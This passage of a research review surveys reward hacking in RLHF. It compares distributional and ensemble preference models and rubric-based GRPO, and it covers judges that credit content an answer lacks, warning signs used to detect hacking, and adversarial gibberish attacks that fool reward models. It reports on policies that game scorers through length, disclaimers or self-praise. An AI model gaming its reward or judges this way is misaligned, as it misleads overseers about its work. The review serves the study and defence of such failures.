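The clearest test of distributional models under optimisation comes from Fang and colleagues, who trained several 3-billion-parameter preference models on MultiPref. Two were Bradley–Terry models, one using vote shares and the other majority labels. A third predicted a normal distribution, and the rest added anchor labels to that design. Fang and colleagues used each model to select among up to 64 answers from a 1-billion-parameter policy and to train that policy with PPO on 20,000 prompts. A separate 13-billion-parameter preference model supplied the gold score.

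The anchor-guided models did best at best-of-*n* selection, and the policies trained on them stayed stable throughout PPO. The three models without anchors performed about equally well at selection, but under PPO, policies trained on the plain normal-distribution model and the majority-label model quickly got worse. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. They don't report the same rapid decline for the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. Predicting a spread therefore did not by itself prevent the decline, and testing only up to best-of-64 would not have revealed it.

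The anchors helped, but at least part of the improvement may come from imitating a better preference model rather than from correcting the spread. The anchors came from stronger outside models, which supplied knowledge that the other proxies lacked. One source, a Skywork preference model, scored 93% on RewardBench. The model trained on its anchors scored 82%, compared with 73% for the plain normal-distribution model and 72% for the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. To measure how much imitation contributed, researchers would need to train an ordinary model on the same anchor labels and put it through the same PPO run.

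Fang and colleagues also found that ranking answers by lower quantiles gave better gold scores in best-of-*n*, which is direct evidence for risk-averse scoring. Its relevance to annotator disagreement is less clear. The anchor labels don't record how people differ, so a penalty on the spread may partly penalise uncertainty due to limited knowledge.

### The diffusion model's training run

Wang and colleagues used their diffusion model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, and compared it with policies trained on FsfairX, which outputs a single score, and ArmoRM, which combines named features. All three runs started from the same policy and used the same 62,880 prompts. GPT-4.1 graded the resulting policies on two benchmarks of chatbot answers:

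| Policy | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| Trained on ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| Trained on FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Trained on the diffusion model | 2.0 | 74.8 |

The diffusion model raised the starting policy's Arena-Hard score from 1.0 to 2.0, but small differences are hard to interpret so near the bottom of the scale. On MT-Bench, every preference model raised the score by at least 12 points, and the diffusion model led FsfairX by 1.2 points. ArmoRM came last on both benchmarks, even though it is the most explicitly compositional of the three.

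Wang and colleagues averaged the 32 samples and the 19 features into a single reward for PPO, so the run tests the diffusion model's average score but not its spread. A better estimate of the mean, perhaps due to the extra training data, could explain the whole improvement. They also compared only the finished policies with the starting one, so the results don't show whether quality peaked during training and then fell.

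Their best-of-*n* tests do use the spread, and part of the evaluation has an unusually good gold standard. PPE Correctness contains 2,555 prompts with automatically checkable answers, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. A persuasive but wrong answer can't win there. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean changed the average success rate as follows:

| Number of answers | Ranked by mean | Ranked by mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | Gain |
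|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.21% | 51.27% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 54.33% | 54.45% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 56.24% | 56.40% | 0.17 |
| 16 | 57.38% | 57.56% | 0.18 |
| 32 | 57.64% | 57.80% | 0.16 |

A gain of 0.16 points is about four prompts out of 2,555. The gains on RMB were also below 0.4 points. If the penalty mainly prevented overoptimisation, its benefit should grow with the number of answers. It increased up to 16 answers, but not from 16 to 32. However, success under the plain mean was still rising at 32, so there was little overoptimisation for the penalty to prevent.

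### Caps and floors for separate scores

A compositional score can go wrong on a single feature. Suppose people like more detail up to a rating of 7 out of 10 and find anything above that tiresome, but value accuracy up to 10. A weighted sum that rewards detail below 7 also rewards it above 7. Lowering the weight on detail makes the reward smaller, but more detail still raises the score.

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) instead proposed capping each component's score at a value they call its proxy point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts their method to a learned preference model. The researchers train policies to maximise the model's score (the proxy score) with no KL penalty, and plot it against a gold score. The proxy point is the proxy score beyond which the gold score stops improving. They repeat this several times and keep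 the lowest proxy point. They then train a new policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the original policy.

This works like early stopping with a separate stopping point for each component, but finding those points requires a gold score. If developers could easily obtain gold scores repeatedly, they would have less need for a proxy. The stopping points may also shift when several component scores rise together. A policy that explains its reasoning more fully may become both more accurate and more detailed, so a limit found by training on detail alone could be too low or too high. The 2025 adaptation doesn't test this because it uses only one preference model.

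A cap prevents a policy from overusing a component but not from neglecting it, which a floor can prevent. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies policies that maximise one main score while keeping each of the others above its own threshold. Its guarantees concern the convergence of the optimisation. They don't ensure that an answer above the safety threshold is safe, because the thresholds apply to learned scores and a policy may clear them by exploiting errors in those scores.

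Some composites need no learned components. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) built a score from answer length, repetition and relevance to the question, and varied the scoring by question type. It then trained policies on this score and checked whether a gold preference model's score rose with it throughout training. This set-up also helps check the gold model, because the more closely such crude features can imitate its score, the less likely a rise in that score is to reflect real improvements in quality.

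A more general option, listed in the survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues, is to watch for warning signs during training and stop before quality collapses. Separate feature scores should make this easier, since a sudden rise in one score, which a single average could hide, might be an early sign of trouble before the total looks suspicious.

### Limiting the worst answers

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining both redesigns and testing the resulting policy. Its method, RAD, keeps the separate helpfulness and cost models of *Safe RLHF*, but limits the whole distribution of costs instead of the average cost. This distribution covers the policy's answers across many prompts. It doesn't represent disagreement about any one answer, so it would exist even if all annotators agreed.

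RAD sorts the costs of the new policy's answers from lowest to highest, does the same for the original policy, and compares the two at each quantile. If *Q*(*q*) is the cost at quantile *q* and *w*(*q*) is the weight on that quantile, training aims for

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{original}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

Chittepu and colleagues set *κ* to 10. The formula counts reductions in cost but ignores increases, which matters when all quantiles have equal weight. Suppose costs fall by 12 points at the lowest 90% of quantiles and rise by 50 at the highest 10%. The formula gives 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the policy passes, even though its worst answers are much worse. Average cost has fallen by only 5.8, so a rule requiring an average reduction of 10 would reject this policy. Chittepu and colleagues report that such increases typically shrink towards zero by the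 end of training.

Putting more weight on the highest costs reduces this problem. One version counts only the worst tenth, so the policy in the example would score zero. Two others use exponential and power weights, which count every quantile but emphasise the worst ones.

Chittepu and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter policies with each version and compared them with a policy trained by *Safe RLHF*. The cost model judged whether answers to ordinary test prompts were safe. GPT-4o-mini then compared the policies on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content that they had not used in training. These are averages over three runs:

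| Training method | Safe answers, by the cost model | Less harmful than *Safe RLHF* on HarmBench | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| RAD, worst tenth only | 97% | 29% | 47% | 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30% | 49% | 21% |

Before this training, the policy gave safe answers 55% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a separate harm score, and controlling the worst costs further reduced unsafe answers from 7% to 3 or 4%. But these figures come from the same cost model that was used to train the policies, so they are a proxy measure of safety.

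On HarmBench, which has an independent judge, the advantage was modest. Power weights gave the clearest gain, with wins exceeding losses by about 10 points and standard deviations of 2 to 3 points across the three runs. The version with equal weights did no better than *Safe RLHF*, which suggests that the gain came from emphasising the worst costs. The training algorithm is a less likely explanation, since all the RAD versions, including this one, used a simpler algorithm than *Safe RLHF*.

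One of the more cautious versions, which counted only the worst tenth, won fewer helpfulness comparisons against *Safe RLHF*, while those with exponential and power weights stayed about level. The helpfulness model used in training judged these comparisons, so their results are also proxy scores. The HarmBench comparison has the same weakness as the jailbreak pairs, because the judge assessed only which answer was less harmful, and a bare refusal does well by that measure.

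RAD also doesn't measure how uncertain the cost model is about its scores. If the cost model wrongly scores a harmful answer as safe, that answer falls among the lowest costs, where tail weights have the least effect. An ensemble of cost models could flag some of these answers, but Chittepu and colleagues used only one model.

### How much optimisation each study applied

| Study | Most extensive selection | KL divergence | Reinforcement learning | Score treated as the truth |
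|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues | best of 256 | 4.5 | none | preference models |
| Coste and colleagues | best of 12,500 | 8.4 | PPO | preference model |
| Fang and colleagues | best of 64 | 3.2 | PPO, about 310 rounds of 64 answers | preference model |
| Wang and colleagues | best of 32 | 2.5 | PPO, 131 rounds of 480 answers | correct answers; GPT-4.1 |
| Chittepu and colleagues | none | – | policy-gradient training | cost model; GPT-4o-mini |

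Effect sizes from these studies can't be ranked directly because a 15-point lead in win rate over a weak ordinary model, a gold score that stops falling and a 0.16-point gain in correct answers measure different things. The number of training rounds doesn't convert into a KL divergence either, so we can't tell which PPO run pushed its policy furthest.

The amount of selection helps explain the contrast between ensembles and the diffusion model. Coste and colleagues tested their penalties far into the range where an ordinary proxy might fail, and they made a large difference. Wang and colleagues tested theirs with at most 32 answers, while accuracy was still improving without it. A penalty on predicted spread might do more at best-of-10,000, or it might fail there because the spread doesn't widen on unfamiliar answers. The plain normal-distribution model's decline under PPO makes the second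 outcome a real possibility. But it doesn't show how risk-averse scoring would perform under PPO, because Wang and colleagues trained their policy on the mean, and Fang and colleagues report results for low quantiles only in best-of-*n*. Testing Siththaranjan and colleagues' original proposal would require training a policy on the low quantile itself, and then measuring both its gold score and its response to jailbreaks.

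## Reinforcement learning on rules and rubrics

A rubric splits a score into more parts than most other compositional designs, and developers usually optimise policies against it with reinforcement learning, most often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, often 8 or 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Because only differences within the group count, one criterion that a judge wrongly credits can change which answers training reinforces.

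### Judges that credit missing content

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied two causes of hacking separately: a judge that misapplies the rubric, and a rubric that omits something important. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but took no part in training. Any gap between the judge's and the panel's scores therefore came from how they applied the criteria.

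Under the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. On medical prompts, the panel's score went from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36, so the policy had learned something real as well as how to please the judge. To measure the second part, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited in each stretch of 25 training steps. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

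| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel on the untrained policy's answers | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of false credits can rise even if the policy gets no better at fooling the judge. If every stretch of training brings 40 false credits, they make up 40% of the total when the policy also earns 60 genuine ones, and 67% when it earns only 20. An outside test, HealthBench, gives clearer evidence of harm. It consists of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The weak-judge policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text says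 a quarter. The strong-judge policy peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The two judges differed much less on fixed answers, which nobody had optimised, than in training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with medical experts' pass or fail labels, using an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80. The panel's members scored 80 to 81, about the same as the strong judge, so some of the credits they rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct.

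Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits and used GPT-5.4 to describe what went wrong in each. In 36%, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion that required several things. In 35%, it treated something implied or missing as if the answer had stated it, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a broadly relevant passage in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. The rejected share under the weak judge rose by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

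*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly tests whether credit depends on the required content. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion is met only if the policy asks where the patient lives. The policy says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the two judges gave credit to 93% and 95%, respectively. Some of the credited answers may have lacked the required content from the start, so these rates may not apply to ordinary answers. Even so, the judges' decisions to give credit depended only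 weakly on the content that was supposed to earn it.

In Fan and Yoon's repair, the judge gives three scores per criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. This applies the minimum rule within a single criterion, so an answer can't make up for missing content by sounding satisfactory. The full method also revises the rubric between stages of training and rewards an answer when a small model can use it to answer factual questions. It raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, by 6 to 20 points over GRPO with an ordinary judge, and raised scores on a harder version of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2 points. These gains are for the full method, so they don't show how much taking the minimum contributed.

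### Rubrics that omit what matters

A better judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues took the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge, and compared its answers with the untrained policy's on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when judging without them. The paper's table excludes prompts on which either verdict was a tie, and gives 86% and 82% for the remaining 432.

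Without the rubrics, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were almost three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters against 2,086. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria, and those that check whether an answer contains something carried 90.2% of the weight.

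Such a check can still require accuracy. More than half of that 90.2% was for specific assertions, such as the fact that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which an answer must get right to earn the credit. But these criteria don't penalize false claims elsewhere in the answer. Only 3.6% of the weight was for checking that the answer as a whole was correct, and 5.0% was for avoiding something specific. This resembles the situation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features, because adding content raises the score while conciseness barely counts.

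Safety disclaimers show that a policy can satisfy a criterion without achieving its purpose. The policy satisfied 26% of the disclaimer criteria (by weight) before training and 60% afterwards, the largest gain of any category, yet its safety rating fell slightly. False claims also became more common, mainly because answers became longer and so contained more claims. Among answers to the same prompt, rubric score had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false.

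The 78.4% partly reflects the judges' instructions, which were to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. With more neutral instructions, the trained policy might have done better. The preference was much weaker on HealthBench's prompts, where judges without a rubric favoured the untrained policy on 57% of untied prompts and rated it only 0.24 points higher overall.

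A stronger judge reduced the damage even by this standard. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Each setting had only one training run, so part of these differences could be due to chance.

### Parts that fall while the total rises

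Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tracked the components of the total rubric score during training. They sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. The total kept rising while the communication style score stalled. Criteria for conciseness make up a third of that dimension's weight, and the policy satisfied fewer and fewer of them.

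Xia and colleagues also removed from each dimension's score the part that other dimensions could predict. The remainder fell for both communication style and factual reliability. The factual score therefore lagged behind what the rest of the rubric would predict, though the score itself may not have fallen. The decline in conciseness is firmer evidence because it appears in the original scores.

They attribute the pattern to weights, since dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominate the total. Their first repair, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), makes answers compete within each dimension. It standardises each dimension's scores across the group of answers and then averages the dimensions equally. Here is an invented example with three answers and two dimensions:

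| Answer | Content (90% of weight) | Style (10%) | Weighted sum | Content, standardised | Style, standardised | FRDA average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | +0.93 | −1.22 | −0.15 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | +0.46 | +1.22 | +0.84 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.41 | −1.39 | 0.00 | −0.69 |

The weighted sum favours A, which has slightly better content and a terrible style. FRDA favours B, which does well on both.

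Xia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 600 steps and compared FRDA with the weighted sum and with a method that randomly omits half the criteria at each step. These are average test scores from step 400 onwards:

| Training score | Chat (Arena-Hard v2.0) | Science (ResearchQA) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Medicine (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
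| Random omission | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| FRDA | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

FRDA's nine-point gain over the weighted sum on GPQA Diamond can't come from pleasing a judge, because the benchmark has objectively correct answers. Slower training is also unlikely to explain the gain, since the rubric total rose about as fast under FRDA as under the weighted sum. The gain was smallest in medicine, where the weights were already the most balanced. Standardising the scores is essential. Averaging the five raw scores equally gave 64.8 on Arena-Hard, worse than the original weighted sum.

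However, FRDA discards the developer's priorities between dimensions, so safety counts no more than style. It also magnifies small differences. If all eight answers in a group are safe but the judge wrongly fails one, that answer's standardised safety score is −2.6.

To cover qualities that the rubric omits, Xia and colleagues add the score of an ordinary preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as another dimension, after removing the part that the rubric already explains. This raised the Arena-Hard average to 79.6. Training on the preference model alone reached 77.1, compared with 72.5 for the best result with rubrics alone, so on this test a good single score was a better training target than a decomposed one. But Arena-Hard's judge may share some of Skywork's preferences, and Xia and colleagues ran this comparison only on chat.

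### Randomly omitting criteria

Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed rubric instead of the range of rubrics that could apply. In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues therefore drop a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all the answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so GRPO can still compare them.

Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from the first answer, which should slow the learning of a trick that satisfies only one criterion.

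Yang and colleagues trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the gold score. For their 8-billion-parameter policies, the gold scores were:

| Test | Training rubric | Highest gold score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | complete | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | half the criteria omitted | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | complete | 67.5 | 50.4 |
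| ResearchQA | half the criteria omitted | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Omission mainly reduced the decline after the peak. On ResearchQA, the gold score fell 16 points from its peak with omission and 22 without. A developer who could recognise the peak would do better to stop there with the complete rubric than to continue to step 600 with half of it. Omission is most useful when developers cannot afford to run the gold judge often enough to find the peak. The advantage lasted through two passes over the training data, and Xia and colleagues' results confirm it in separate training runs.

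Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of omission, both are omitted only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that omitting similar criteria together improved the gold score further. A published method that instead gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group did worse than the unchanged rubric. On average, omission leaves the training target almost unchanged, so qualities missing from the full rubric still go unrewarded.

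### Revising rubrics before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training starts. For each prompt, a language model writes a bad answer meant to pass the current rubric. One judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that it has a serious defect. A repair model then revises the rubric so that the answer no longer passes, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, and the revised rubric catches the error.

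Averaged over nine test sets, the revised rubrics ranked fixed pairs of answers correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Having the attacking model write actual bad answers helped, since accuracy was only 71.7% when it described possible defects instead. The average number of criteria barely grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests), so most of the gain came from better criteria.

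Training on these rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and test measure, though often by a small margin. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, was 42.4%, compared with 41.9% for a competing method and 40.0% before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues take the gains under length control as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, but a higher final win rate could also come from better guidance early in training. To distinguish these explanations, they would need to track the rubric score and a gold score throughout a run.

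### Disagreement between judges

A rubric score can also include a measure of uncertainty, which is part of the distributional approach. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on fixed rubrics with five different judges. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge, so the largest gain was about twice the smallest.

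Their method, RaRE, combines two judges that each rate an answer from 1 to 5 after reading the whole rubric. It reads the probability each judge assigns to every rating, which gives a distribution instead of a single number. The average of that distribution is the judge's score, and RaRE weights each score by 1/(1 + variance), so a more confident judge counts for more. If the two judges' scores differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points in the medical runs), RaRE replaces the answer's score with the average score of the other answers in its group, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages that answer.

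| Training score | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Both, weighted, with disputed answers neutralised | 0.364 |

GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, but RaRE still came first when a judge from another model family regraded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, its lead over the best single judge (41.2% against 40.6%) was not statistically significant.

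The medical gain looks uncertain because the results vary with the threshold. With another pair of judges, neutralising 5% of answers raised the score on a HealthBench subset from 0.314 to 0.330, but neutralising 2% lowered it to 0.273. Such a small change in the data is unlikely to have opposite effects, so variation between training runs may explain much of the difference. The confidence intervals for HealthBench don't cover that variation.

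RaRE also treats uncertainty differently from risk-averse scoring. If one judge gives an answer 5 and the other gives it 2, a cautious rule would use the 2 and training would discourage the answer, whereas RaRE ignores the answer, even if the lower rating came from the only judge to notice a danger. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

The confidence weights can even raise an answer's score because a judge is unsure about it. Suppose one judge is certain that an answer deserves 4, while the other thinks it equally likely to deserve 1 or 5. The second judge's average is 3 and its variance is 4, so its weight is only 0.2. The combined score is 3.83, higher than the plain average of 3.5, although one judge saw a 50% chance that the answer was terrible. RaRE is therefore a way to filter noisy scores, and its results provide little evidence on whether scoring divisive answers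 cautiously prevents hacking.

### What OpenAI reported from use

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI compared safety training using rule-based rewards with training on human safety labels and training on helpfulness alone. They gave each policy an F1 score, which combines safety on dangerous requests with usefulness on safe ones. The policy trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for human labels and 95.8 for helpfulness alone.

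F1 here combines safety with avoiding wrongful refusals and penalises imbalance between them, so a policy that never gave unsafe content would score 91.7 if it wrongly refused about 15% of safe requests. Mu and colleagues report that training with rules was about as safe as training with human labels and led to far fewer refusals of safe requests, which accounts for much of its 5.4-point advantage. The advantage over training for helpfulness alone was only 1.3 points. They also found that the rules improved policies trained with other preference models, both overcautious ones and ones that sometimes preferred unsafe answers. The results cover safety behaviour under a simplified content policy with four kinds of content. An F1 score for a finished policy can't show whether it had begun to exploit the rules.

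OpenAI makes broader claims about its products. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that OpenAI has used the method and that the method significantly enhances the safety of its systems. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported that "safe-completions", which aim to give as much help as is safe, improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training. The controlled experiments it cited are better evidence for this than its comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, because the two products differ in many other ways. But improvements in safety and helpfulness don't show how often a policy exploits the scores used to train it.

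Companies have measured such exploitation in small open models. Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, Rubric Dropout has many authors from there, and Xia and colleagues did their study at Baidu. The policies they trained had at most 32 billion parameters, so it remains uncertain how often leading chatbots exploit rubrics in training.

### Detecting hacking during training

The start of reward hacking is hard to detect when a judge's biases are unknown, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known ones in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or self-praise, and tracked the score without the bonus separately. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.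 It did so sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, which suggests that biases tied to real quality are the most urgent to look for.

The damage did not always show on ordinary benchmarks. A policy given a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 when trained without the bonus and 42.8 before training. A policy given a bonus for using certain words scored 3 points lower on HealthBench than one trained without it, but almost the same on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 10.6).

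Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak judges, it then stopped narrowing even though the training score kept rising.

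This warning sign can't detect a fault in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing to the end, yet when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained policy's answers to the trained policy's.

Decomposition therefore did not prevent hacking in these experiments. Much of the hacking exploited criteria that were too easy to satisfy or qualities the criteria left out, often by making answers longer, with more facts and disclaimers. Named criteria made the problem easier to diagnose, because researchers could identify individual criteria that had been wrongly credited and see conciseness fall while the total score rose. But they needed stronger judges to find those errors, and had to judge answers without the rubric to discover what it had missed.

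## Deliberate attacks on the model, the judge and the labels

An attacker who searches for a preference model's errors depends much less on luck than a policy in ordinary training, which finds them only if it happens to write the answers that expose them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a judge that accepted every mathematics answer that lacked the usual box around the final result, whether the answer was right or wrong. One policy began to exploit this at step 150. Another, not primed to write such answers, wrote only 5 of them in 76,800 samples and never exploited the loophole.

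Tests built from ready-made flaws, such as Liu and colleagues' RewardHackBench, can't reveal the errors that an attacker finds by repeatedly editing an answer. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, chose 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 on which every preference model they tested had scored the good answer above three bad ones. A program then made small edits to each bad answer, kept the highest-scoring versions and repeated this for up to 512 rounds. Depending on the kind of edit, 93% to 99% of the bad answers eventually outscored the good one, usually within about 100 rounds. Substituting plausible words might occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one, but scrambling letters and duplicating words hardly ever would, and those edits succeeded 93% of the time.

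### Searching for a preference model's worst errors

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to produce text that gets a high score but makes no sense to a reader. The attacker saw only the scores. Its main target was a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that ranked first on RewardBench 2:

| Text | Mean score | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
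|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random gibberish | −3.4 | 0% |
| Attacker's gibberish before training | −18.2 | 1% |
| Attacker's gibberish after training | 43.8 | 100% |

A developer who tried only random gibberish would have concluded that the model handles nonsense well. A second version of the attack succeeded 98% of the time, and both versions succeeded at least 93% of the time against a related model built on Qwen. However, the attack scrambled the attacker's words and had no KL penalty. An ordinary policy that starts from fluent text is unlikely to produce similar text, and a simple readability check would probably stop it if it did.

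Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for errors on answers closer to what a policy might write. They trained a policy to produce answers that the target model scored above the average for ordinary answers but a second preference model scored very low. The second model stood in for human checks, which would cost too much to run on every answer. An attack counted as a success if the target scored the attacking answer above another answer that people preferred. For comparison, they also trained ordinary policies against each target for three times the optimal training time.

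| Target | Parameters | Attack, judged by people | Overtrained policy, judged by people | Attack, judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 100% | 20% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 82% |

People judged about 50 pairs for each method, so most of the figures have standard errors of 5 or 6 points, but the attack clearly found far more failures than long training did. In a separate test with a gold score, the overtrained policy still wrote mostly good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

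People judged most of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model successful, but Llama 405B judged only 24% of them successful (last column). Using Llama 405B as the only judge would therefore have made the preference model look fairly robust. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool language-model judges as well as the preference model.

### When disagreement reveals an error

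The attack uses the spread between two preference models' scores to find errors, so it should work best where a wide spread indicates a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues tested this by correlating the spread with a gold score for quality. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from the attacking policy, where a wider spread usually meant a worse answer. The target model gave both sets similar scores, so a wide spread on the attacking policy's answers mainly reflected a low score from the second model, which was usually right.

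This helps explain why a constant penalty on spread gives mixed results. The penalty mostly adds noise among ordinary answers but can catch serious errors among extreme ones. A penalty applied only above a high threshold might work better, and Bukharin and colleagues use a similar threshold to choose which attacks to keep.

But the search misses any answer that both models overrate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this limit applies to any method that uses only the models' scores. If four models each give an answer 8 points, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all four may overrate it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a human rating or an automatic check.

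Scoring models often seem to share errors. Afrin and Shihab estimate that averaging four of them reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured error against another model's scores, and they show that mistakes in such reference scores look like errors the four models share. In a separate test with checkable answers, they used five models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Penalizing disagreement among the models led to a correct answer on 13 problems, compared with 12 for the plain average. The policy that generated the answers was weak, and 59% of the problems had no correct answer to choose, so the penalty might help more with a better policy.

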